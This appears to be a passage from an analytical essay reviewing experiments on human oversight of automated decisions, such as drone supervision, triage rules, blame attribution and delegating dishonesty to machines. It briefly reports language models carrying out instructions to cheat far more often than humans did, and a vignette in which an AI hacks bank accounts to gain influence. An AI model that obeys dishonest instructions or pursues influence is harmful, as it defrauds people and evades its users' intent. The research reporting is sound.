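A larger drone experiment suggests that felt responsibility doesn't fall steadily as people lose options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 274 people who each oversaw ten flights of an autonomous delivery drone. Every flight ran into a problem, such as a broken camera or bad weather. The video then stopped, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what to do. There were six possible actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classified as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six and others from four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the available actions, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

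Participants with only one option felt much less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and had understood less about it. Participants with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from one another. An overseer can apparently lose two thirds of her options and feel as responsible as before, as long as she still has a choice.

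Decision quality followed the same pattern. Participants with one option made better decisions, since that option was always the right one in the first nine flights, but removing two or four of the six options did not improve decisions. Restricting people helped only when it left them no choice, which also removed their sense of responsibility. Faas and colleagues reasonably ask whether human oversight makes sense under such conditions. If the machine is good enough to leave one safe action, the person adds little to the decision but can still be blamed for it.

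The researchers made every action in the tenth flight lead to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one, and asked about responsibility afterwards. Nobody could have saved that drone, whether they had one option or six, yet people who had been able to choose felt considerably more responsible for "the crash of the drone". Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on the appearance of choice rather than their power over the outcome.

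A more mundane possibility is that participants with several options were thinking of crashes in the earlier flights. They had made more mistakes in those flights, so they had probably crashed more drones by choosing badly. Asking specifically about the tenth flight would have settled this.

Either way, a designer who wanted overseers to feel responsible could exploit the effect by giving them two buttons, neither of which improves the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that they should not count as oversight under rules like the EU's AI Act. The four questions in the triage experiments might have had the same effect on participants whose answers changed nothing, though they were not intended as a trick.

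*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, covers motivation. Participants given only one option felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over the ten flights. Those flights took well under an hour, so an overseer who confirms a machine's only suggestion all day could lose interest long before the machine makes its first serious mistake. This is one argument for control before deployment, which doesn't require anyone to spend the day confirming suggestions.

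Participants also rated how responsible the developer and the AI were. Their ratings of the developer did not depend on how many options they had. Ratings of the AI differed between people with one option and people with six, although the paper's abstract says they did not change. Participants with a choice spread responsibility over themselves, the AI and its developer. The researchers consider this a mistake because, on most philosophical accounts, a drone's software can't be morally responsible for anything.

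### Half of them did not notice

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, many participants did not notice when a machine took most of the decisions away from them, which suggests that people's sense of control is not a good guide to how much control they have. In the experiment, 72 people supervised two firefighting robots, Brutus and Titus, each in a burning building with 14 offices. The robots searched for victims and put out fires. When a difficult decision came up, such as whether to send in firefighters for a critically injured victim, the robot estimated how morally sensitive the situation was and then either made the decision itself or handed it to the participant.

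The estimates came from formulas that the researchers had fitted to a survey of 54 people, using features that the Rotterdam fire brigade considered important. The formula for sending in a rescuer starts at 6.47 points and subtracts 0.05 for every minute left before the building collapses, 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit, and 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the limit and a victim near the source, the score is 6.47 − 2 − 0.48 = 3.99.

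One robot handed the participant every decision that scored above 3.5, and the other handed over only those that scored above 5. The first robot would leave the rescue in this example to the participant, while the second would decide it itself. The researchers set the two limits on either side of 4.2, the point at which survey respondents stopped being comfortable with a machine deciding. Participants could take back any decision or give one to the robot.

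The cautious robot left 71 percent of the decisions to people, and the independent robot left them 19 percent. Only 53 percent of participants noticed a difference between the robots. Of those who did, 58 percent preferred the cautious robot, 29 percent preferred the independent one, and the rest had no preference. So about 22 of the 72 participants both noticed the difference and preferred the robot that gave them more decisions.

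People nevertheless responded to the difference, though they may not have been able to name it. Moral trust, agreement and the score for meaningful human control were all higher with the cautious robot, but trust in its competence was not.

The score for meaningful human control deserves some scepticism. It was the lowest of five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the experience of control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, appropriate interventions, and understanding of one's own responsibility. Using the lowest makes sense if control is only as good as its weakest part. But the measure of interventions worked differently for the two robots. Participants lost points if they failed to take back a decision that scored above 4.1 from the independent robot, but they could not fail this way with the cautious robot, which had already handed those decisions over. Interventions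 set the final score in 19 percent of cases with the independent robot and in 1 percent with the cautious one, so part of the cautious robot's advantage was built into the measure.

The type of explanation the robots gave changed what people did. Some participants saw only the sensitivity score, some also saw how much each feature had contributed to it, and some saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Those who saw consequences took more decisions back from the robot. With the independent robot, they took back more as the situation became more sensitive, while the other groups did not. A participant who reads that a victim may suffocate has a reason to step in that she wouldn't get from a bar chart of temperature and smoke. Someone who instructs a machine beforehand could use the same information when writing the rules, but she would have to get it from simulated cases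 because she won't be there for the real ones.

### Feeling in control of a car

Behaviour may be a more reliable measure of control than questionnaires. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a driving simulator. Twenty-four drivers sat behind a motorised steering wheel and wore a virtual-reality headset while a partly automated car overtook slower traffic on a country road. In every automated drive, the system failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards him without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision.

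The drivers tried two ways of sharing the wheel, with four drives each. Under shared control, driver and machine both pushed on the wheel continuously. Under traded control, the machine let go when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took over again when the driver stopped. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, felt responsible and understood the car, among other things.

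The researchers expected drivers to feel more in control when they reacted faster, pushed less hard, corrected less often, drove more smoothly and stayed further from the motorcyclist. They confirmed none of these five predictions, and drivers who reacted more slowly actually reported more control. The researchers also predicted that drivers would feel more responsible when they took over more often or deviated further from the machine's planned path, but found no evidence of either effect.

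People reacted faster under shared control and also seemed to feel more in control under it. This doesn't fit well with one explanation George and colleagues considered, that drivers who felt in control had become complacent and so reacted late. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger movement, which feels more like being in charge. The link between late reactions and feeling in control may also be due to chance. The researchers tested 15 links between behaviour and ratings, and if none were real, the chance of at least one result as strong as the one for reaction time would still be about one in five.

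The researchers confirmed one of their 15 predictions, with much stronger evidence. The more the driver and the machine pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood her intentions. But the car was following a path the researchers had recorded beforehand and did not adapt to any driver, so she felt understood when that path happened to suit her. A doctor could easily get the same impression from the faulty bed machine, whose factory settings happened to match her judgment.

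Drivers wrote that they felt more responsible in dangerous moments and when they distrusted the system, and less responsible on a straight, empty road. One driver felt less responsible after the wheel had forced certain moves. If distrust keeps people feeling responsible, those who instruct a machine may gradually feel less responsible as it follows their instructions well for months, even though they are as answerable as on the first day.

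The researchers call their results preliminary because they studied 24 young people from one university and its surroundings. They also measured behaviour over whole drives, but a driver's sense of control may depend on two seconds next to the motorcyclist. Felt control may therefore still be related to behaviour, but nobody has yet found a way to infer it from what a driver does, or to predict from her ratings how well she would handle a failure.

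### Approving a choice that somebody else made

A doctor who has no say while a machine acts can still review the results later and approve them or object. But experiments on choice blindness suggest that people often fail to notice when a decision goes against what they had wanted, so the doctor's approval may not be good evidence of control.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published the original experiment in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13 percent of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter if we include those they said afterwards they had suspected. In the remaining swaps, they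 explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing details that the face they had chosen lacked. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

A mild preference for one face over another is a matter of taste and easy to lose track of, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg repeated the trick in 2012 with moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a questionnaire attached to a clipboard. Some rated general principles, and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic. When participants turned the page, a patch of glue pulled a strip of paper off the first sheet and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Their ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that monitoring should be allowed now appeared to have agreed that it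 should be forbidden.

The experimenters then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of their two. Many then argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The same group ran a political version before Sweden's 2010 election, in which voters noticed no more than 22 percent of the altered answers.

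These results make the contentment scores in the triage experiment weaker evidence of control. A participant who sees a patient again alongside the machine's decision can find a reason for the outcome and report that she is content. If she could do the same for the opposite outcome, her contentment does not show that the machine followed her values, or even that she remembers what they were.

The parallel isn't exact. People in the choice-blindness experiments believed they were looking at their own choices and had no reason to suspect a trick, whereas the triage participants knew that the pre-instructed machine had placed the patients. People may defend a machine's decision less readily than their own. Some participants in the choice-blindness experiments may also have noticed something and kept quiet out of politeness. A doctor who reads that a severely ill patient died on the ward has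 far more reason to look closely than someone rating photographs, but she will have sixty decisions to review, and most of them won't end in a death.

Researchers could test how well the doctor's evening review checks the machine by running the day's patients through it twice, once with her answers and once with the opposite answers, and showing her the two sets of decisions mixed together. If she objects mainly to the reversed decisions, her approval of the others is some evidence that they reflect her answers. If she approves of both equally often, her review provides no check on the machine. A hospital could also use a few reversed cases to keep its reviewers alert, as long as it told them that such cases would occur.

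An easier precaution is to ask the doctor to place five or six of the day's patients herself before she sees where the machine placed them, and then compare the two. She would have no machine decision to rationalise when she made her own. The comparison would also reveal where her judgement of a patient differs from her own rule, which her satisfaction with finished decisions cannot do.

### Blame for the person who gave the instructions

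When a machine's decision harms someone, outsiders also judge the person who instructed it, and their view of her part may differ from her own. Courts have reason to consider these judgements because decisions on legal causation often rest on common sense.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in Britain and the United States short stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and its victims lose money. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user told it only to make money, and the AI chose the method. In a third, the AI also chose the goal, because it concluded that money would increase its influence. Each participant read one version, and 50 to 60 people read each. They rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on blame, on how much each had caused the losses,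 and on how far each could have foreseen them.

The researchers later reversed the roles for a new group of about 160 people. The AI gave the instruction, and a human did the hacking without help. Together, the stories allow a rough comparison between someone who instructs a machine and someone who acts directly:

| Who did what | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human ordered the hacking, AI carried it out | 87 | 47 |
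| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI ordered the hacking, human carried it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

A person who specified the harmful act and left a machine to carry it out got as much blame as a person who committed it himself. A person who specified only an innocent goal got a little over half as much blame as one who chose the hacking and did it himself. Ratings of causation followed the same pattern.

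In the third row, participants gave 49 points to a user who had asked for nothing of the kind, practically the same as to one who had told the AI to make money. They seem to have blamed both users for using the AI at all, regardless of the goal they gave it.

When one person orders an act and another carries it out, people usually hold the one who carried it out more responsible. When an AI carried out the order, participants instead held the human who gave it more responsible, though he was further from the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because a human can refuse an order, while participants saw an AI under precise instructions as having little freedom to do so. If so, under the strictest form of prior control, in which the rules settle every case, people would place most of the blame on whoever wrote the rules.

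However, the comparison is seriously flawed because the stories vary both how much the human specified and how bad his intentions were. The user who orders a hack is a criminal, unlike the user who asks for money, so the 37-point difference between them can't all be due to the instructions. The doctor specifies a good deal, but she means well and doesn't foresee the death of the severely ill 50-year-old man. The researchers draw on a theory that people assess blame by asking whether someone acted freely, how directly the act brought about the harm, and whether the person wanted or expected it. The doctor answered her questions freely, but her answers led to the death only indirectly, and she did not want it. Observers might well judge her less harshly than either user, or more harshly, since a hospital patient can expect more care than a bank's customer.

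Blame also depended on how the story described the AI and who else was involved. In one experiment, the AI was divided into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but his blame fell from 50 to 28. Another experiment added a developer who had failed to test the system for security problems. Ratings of the user dropped there too, even though this story also said that the user had left the system unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

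Mentioning more of the people and parts involved in a decision therefore seems to reduce the blame on the person who gave the instructions. A hospital's lawyer could describe the bed machine as a program that applies a doctor's answers, or he could add the questionnaire from one company, the scoring rule from another, the national guidelines, and the manager who chose the cut-offs. Both accounts would be true, and a jury would probably blame the doctor less after hearing the longer one. That might be right if the others really did shape the decision. But in the experiment with the divided AI, participants blamed the user less without learning anything new about what he had done.

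Other research is mixed on whether people blame the human or the machine more. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than the humans involved, treated humans and AI about equally in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a human for the same farming decision. None of these settles the doctor's case, and neither do the hacking stories, in which the user gives one order for one task. In a closer test, observers would say how much they blamed the doctor for the patient's death in three versions of the case, with her intentions the same in each. She would place the patient herself in the first, approve the machine's suggestion in the second, and have set the rule that morning in the third.

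## Whether people choose by rule as they would choose case by case

In such a test, the doctor would have the same intentions whether she placed the patient herself or set the rule that morning. Prior control likewise relies on real people setting rules that express what they would want when a case arises. Experiments suggest that the rules people set often differ from the choices they would make case by case, though not always for the worse. In one set of experiments, people who instructed a machine beforehand lied more for money than people who acted for themselves. In another, people who gave instructions beforehand treated strangers more fairly than those who acted for themselves.

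### Lying through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured honesty with die rolls. Each of 597 participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. Everybody saw the same ten rolls, worth 35 cents to an honest participant and 60 cents to one who reported only sixes. The researchers randomly chose who would report the rolls personally and who would instruct a machine, in one of three ways:

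| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine, by explicit rules | Said what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Machine, by examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports: honest, sometimes too high, or all sixes | About 50% |
| Machine, by a broad goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

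In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a machine could instead report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and they were about as honest as the people in the first experiment who had to use it.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine and avoid thinking of herself as a liar. They also mention a real rental-pricing algorithm, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price fixing.

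An explicit rule keeps a person aware of what she is asking for and leaves a record that others can read. Suppose a hospital under pressure to free beds tells its machine to "make the best use of capacity", and the machine starts sending home patients over 80. If the managers had written that rule themselves, they would have seen what they were asking for, and somebody might have objected.

Even participants who wrote explicit rules were about 20 percentage points less honest than those who reported personally, which the researchers had not expected. One possible reason is that a participant who reported personally and wanted the full 60 cents had to lie eight times, each time with the true number in front of her, while a participant who wrote rules filled in a form once. If that is the reason, the doctor's morning session has the same weakness, because she decides about all sixty patients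 at once without seeing any of them.

The 15 percent honesty rate probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time. The order of the conditions is more reliable, because the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers themselves. The doctor also has no money to gain from misplacing a patient, so the results apply more directly to someone who does gain from the instructions, such as a manager whose budget depends on short stays.

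Instructions in ordinary language were closer to explicit rules than to the dial. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Humans and machines differed more in how often they complied. Across this task and a similar one about taxes, human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money, while the machines carried out about 60 to 95 percent. The machines were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the percentages may no longer hold. But a person who instructs an obedient machine loses the second judgement that a human delegate would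 make about the instruction.

### Fairer in advance

Other experiments found that people behave better when they decide beforehand. *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) used simple bargaining games to compare people who dealt directly with a stranger to people who programmed a machine to do it for them.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 20 lottery tickets, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. In a variant called the impunity game, the proposer keeps his share even after a refusal, so refusing is only symbolic. The fourth experiment was a negotiation over the sale of mobile phones, with a buyer who conceded little. The strangers in all four experiments were really scripts that behaved the same way towards everyone.

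| Participants | What the experiment measured | Deciding directly | Programming a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | Tickets offered, out of 20 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 198 | Acceptance of an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 62% | 39% |
| 300 | The same | 60% | 45% |
| 96 | Agreement with the stubborn buyer | 44% | 23% |

The third experiment is the most useful for understanding prior control because it included a group without a machine. These participants said in advance which offers they would accept, and they accepted the unfair offer 46 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as those who programmed a machine. The change therefore seems to come from deciding in advance, whether or not a machine carries out the decision.

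De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who have to cover every situation rely on social norms such as fairness to keep their answers consistent. This fits the people who received offers, since they had to accept or refuse each of 21 possible offers, from no tickets to all 20. An offer of three tickets probably looks worse in a list that includes an offer of ten than it does alone. The explanation fits the proposers less well, because they programmed a single offer and had no range of situations to keep consistent. The difference in their offers was also less than one ticket and barely significant.

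In most of these results, being "fairer" meant refusing bad offers. The people who programmed machines lost tickets by doing so, and in the ultimatum game the stranger lost his share too. In the phone negotiation, people who programmed machines ended up demanding an average of 484 of a possible 760 points, compared with 307 for people who negotiated directly. They may have been standing up to an unfair buyer, but they could also have been stubborn.

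The same three researchers published a larger study of cooperation in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, their simulated car stopped and they could turn on the air conditioning, which made them comfortable but harmed the environment. Half decided on the spot, and the half who programmed the car beforehand were more likely to leave the air conditioning off. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the researchers think programming makes selfish short-term rewards less prominent. The U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* reports that the effect also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma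 without cars.

In one of the later experiments, participants could change the program at any time, and those who programmed still cooperated more. The benefit of deciding in advance therefore did not depend on locking people into their decision, which is encouraging for anyone who wants the doctor to be able to revise her instructions during the day.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found a similar pattern in a different game, though they emphasized commitment more. Six players each started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120 units, everybody kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90 percent chance that they would all lose it. A fair share was 2 units per round, but a player who saw others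 paying less might be tempted to do the same. An agent chosen or programmed before the game would stick to its owner's plan.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When they chose from five ready-made agents, 13 of 15 groups did, and when they programmed their own agents, 7 of 8 did. This is weak support, because even with both kinds of agent pooled, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. Payments also became more unequal with agents, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Köbis and colleagues found the same preference in 74 percent of their participants after the later tasks.

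Other findings are less hopeful. De Melo and colleagues cite some studies in which people programmed their agents to be more demanding or more selfish than they were themselves, and others that found no difference. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports benefits from delegation in some experiments and more selfishness or cheating in others.

Different starting points may explain part of the contrast. In the die-roll task, 95 percent of people were honest when they acted for themselves, so a change in the method could hardly have made them more honest. The proposers who acted directly gave away less than a third of their tickets, so they could have given much more. Temptation also works differently in the air-conditioning and die-roll tasks. People who set a rule for a car's air conditioning decide before they are hot and impatient. People who write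 a rule for die rolls already know that sixes pay best, so deciding early does not remove the temptation.

These results undermine the assumption that the doctor would decide the same way at seven in the morning and at three in the afternoon. They don't show at which time she would be kinder, and none of the participants was allocating hospital beds.

### Wishes written down before an illness

The experiments compared people who wrote rules with other people who decided cases. Medical research on advance care directives, the model for the military procedure in *Meaningful Human Command*, has followed the same people over time.

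Most wishes about treatment near the end of life are fairly stable. In a 2014 review, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma and colleagues found that more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. People who were already seriously ill changed their minds less than healthier older people, and wishes to refuse a treatment were more stable than wishes to receive one. Studies that tracked people's health found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preference.

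Ditto and colleagues, however, found in *Context Changes Choices* (2006) that older people wanted less life-sustaining treatment shortly after a hospital stay than before it. Several months later, their wishes had mostly returned to what they were. A directive written in the week after discharge could therefore misstate what a person wanted for most of the year, although she would have written it with the experience of hospital fresh in her mind.

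When a patient cannot speak, a relative often has to say what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* and found that these stand-ins predicted patients' choices correctly 68 percent of the time. Tossing a coin between accepting and refusing a treatment would be right about half the time. Ditto and colleagues tested whether written instructions help in *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), a randomised trial of 401 older patients and their stand-ins, usually a husband, wife or child. Stand-ins who read a directive the patient had completed predicted the patient's wishes no better than those who had seen no directive, even if they had also discussed it with the patient.

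A machine that follows the doctor's answers resembles such a stand-in, because it has to use a few written statements to decide what to do in a situation they may not describe. People who had lived with the patient for decades found this hard, so the four questions in the triage experiments seem a very weak basis for predicting a doctor's decisions. A machine does have one advantage over a relative, because researchers can train it on hundreds of the doctor's past choices and then measure how often it predicts new ones.

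A person's consistency limits how often a machine can agree with her. If she would send a given patient to the same place on four days out of five, no machine can agree with her more than 80 percent of the time. Anyone comparing the two should therefore measure her consistency before blaming the machine for disagreements.

The comparison with medicine fails in several ways. A patient's directive concerns her own body, and her wish to refuse a feeding tube deserves respect even if others find it unwise. The doctor's rule concerns strangers, so it could be stable and still be unjust to them. The patient may never again be able to correct her directive, whereas the doctor will be just as competent at noon and a colleague could ask her. The doctor can also learn from sixty results a day, while a patient's directive may be used only once. Finally, clinicians interpret a directive and can notice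 that its author plainly did not have this illness in mind, but the bed machine cannot make that kind of check on the doctor's rule.

### What each way of asking can catch

The medical trial suggests that recording someone's wishes is not enough, so the method of asking matters. A short questionnaire shows the direction of a preference, such as whether older patients should come first. It takes a few minutes, so a hospital could repeat it at every shift and notice when a doctor's answers change. But like the triage questions, it omits values that its designers did not think of and does not show how much each value should count.

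Sample cases show how people trade one value against another. A doctor who says that health workers should come first may still give the last bed to a librarian who is much more likely to survive, which shows that her preference has a limit. But three levels of symptoms and four characteristics with two options each already make 48 kinds of patient, so a dozen sample cases cover at most a quarter of them, and software has to infer the choices for the rest. If every sample patient lives with family, the sample also gives the software no information about those who live alone.

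How people supply the examples matters. In the phone negotiation, participants taught the machine by responding to 21 sample offers one at a time. In the die-roll experiment, participants picked a ready-made set of reports, and about half picked a dishonest one. A doctor who places each sample patient herself has to take responsibility for every placement. She could avoid that by choosing between packages labelled "balanced" and "efficient".

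People may also answer sample cases differently because they know a machine will learn from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool used the ultimatum game and found that people gave up reward to teach a machine fairness. The participants' answers may have expressed how they thought a machine should behave, rather than how they would behave themselves. A hospital may want its triage machine to learn from people's views on how a machine should behave, but it should know whether it is collecting those or people's own choices.

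Group deliberation can catch values missing from the list and words that people understand differently. Verdiesen and Dignum (2023), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, tried it in two online sessions with 14 experts from the military, government, research, industry and campaign groups, 12 of whom gave usable answers. In the scenario, an armed drone protecting soldiers as they clear a road of bombs detects movement behind a rock. The experts ranked the drone's options, from only warning the soldiers to firing by itself, then discussed the values at stake and ranked the options again.

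The researchers had prepared a list of 16 values from earlier research and a pilot study. The experts named about ten more, including distinction, necessity and precaution, central principles of the law of war that a questionnaire based on the original list would have missed.

In some options, the drone used face recognition to identify three people as enemies "with a confidence of 99%". During the discussion, military participants took the figure as a sign of reliability, but an expert in computer vision thought it too uncertain. The figure could also apply either to each person or to all three together. If it applies to each person and the errors are independent, the chance of misidentifying at least one of them is about 3 percent. A commander who approved that setting on a form might not realise which risk she had accepted.

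After the discussion, two options changed places in the group's ranking. The experts had ranked a drone that fires when it recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers above one that also identifies the people before firing, and now they ranked it below. Most of them said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that the discussion influenced people without their noticing. But with 12 participants, one or two answering slightly differently the second time could have caused the swap, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion.

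Deliberation also has a weakness, because it produces a group's view while prior control may need one person's. A junior doctor might defer to a senior one in the meeting and then have to answer for rules she never believed in. The methods work best in sequence. A hospital could hold one discussion to settle which values belong on the questionnaire and what its words mean. Working alone, each doctor could then place sample patients to set the trade-offs, and answer the short questionnaire at the start of a shift to show whether anything had changed.

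### Which choice expresses the person

Better questions may narrow the gap between the rules people state and the choices they make in particular cases, but are unlikely to close it. The doctor might say that age should not count and then, in sample cases, keep giving beds to the younger of two patients. In their failed measure of moral control, the triage researchers judged participants' decisions by their earlier answers, but they could equally have done the reverse.

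A good argument for the rule is that the doctor made it when she was rested and had no particular patient in front of her. It treats similar patients alike, without favouring those who are charming or have forceful families, and colleagues can read it and object to it. *Meaningful Human Command* adds that training can speed up gut reactions but not slow, reflective reasoning, so people have to do that reasoning before events speed up. On this view, tiredness and prejudice lead the doctor to make afternoon choices that conflict with her values, much as heat leads the driver to reach for the air conditioning although she cares about the environment.

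The argument for trusting choices made case by case is just as serious. People often find out what they value only when they have to act on it. The doctor can easily say that age should not count when no patient's life depends on it, and the rule may express how she would like to see herself. At the bedside she has information the rule left out, and perhaps she chooses the younger patients because they are more likely to survive. She also has to face the person she turns away. The die-roll participants lied least when they had to make each report themselves, which suggests that dealing with each case directly can keep people honest.

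The experimental results fit either argument. A participant in the impunity game may say beforehand that she will refuse three tickets out of 20, and then accept them when the offer comes. Perhaps she gave up a principle for a small gain, or perhaps she noticed that refusing would not reduce the proposer's share, so her principle had no point here. The honest die-roll reports are ambiguous too. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private, so some participants may have told the truth because they felt watched. Most of us would still prefer the honest report because honesty is better, even though we don't know whether it expresses the participant more truly.

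A hospital can sometimes find out why a doctor's choices in individual cases differ from her rule. It could show her pairs of patients who differ in age but have the same chance of survival. If her preference for the young disappears, she was responding to the chance of survival, and the rule needs a term for it. If the preference remains, she has to decide whether she believes in it or is ashamed of it. The hospital should ask her before reminding her what she wrote, since people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended whatever they took to be their own answer.

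A person's judgment after comparing her rule with her choices in particular cases is better evidence of her values than the rule or the choices alone. If she is still undecided, neither can be treated as the true record of what she wants. If she can control the machine only before deployment, it will follow the rule even if she is undecided, so she needs to make the comparison before she starts it.
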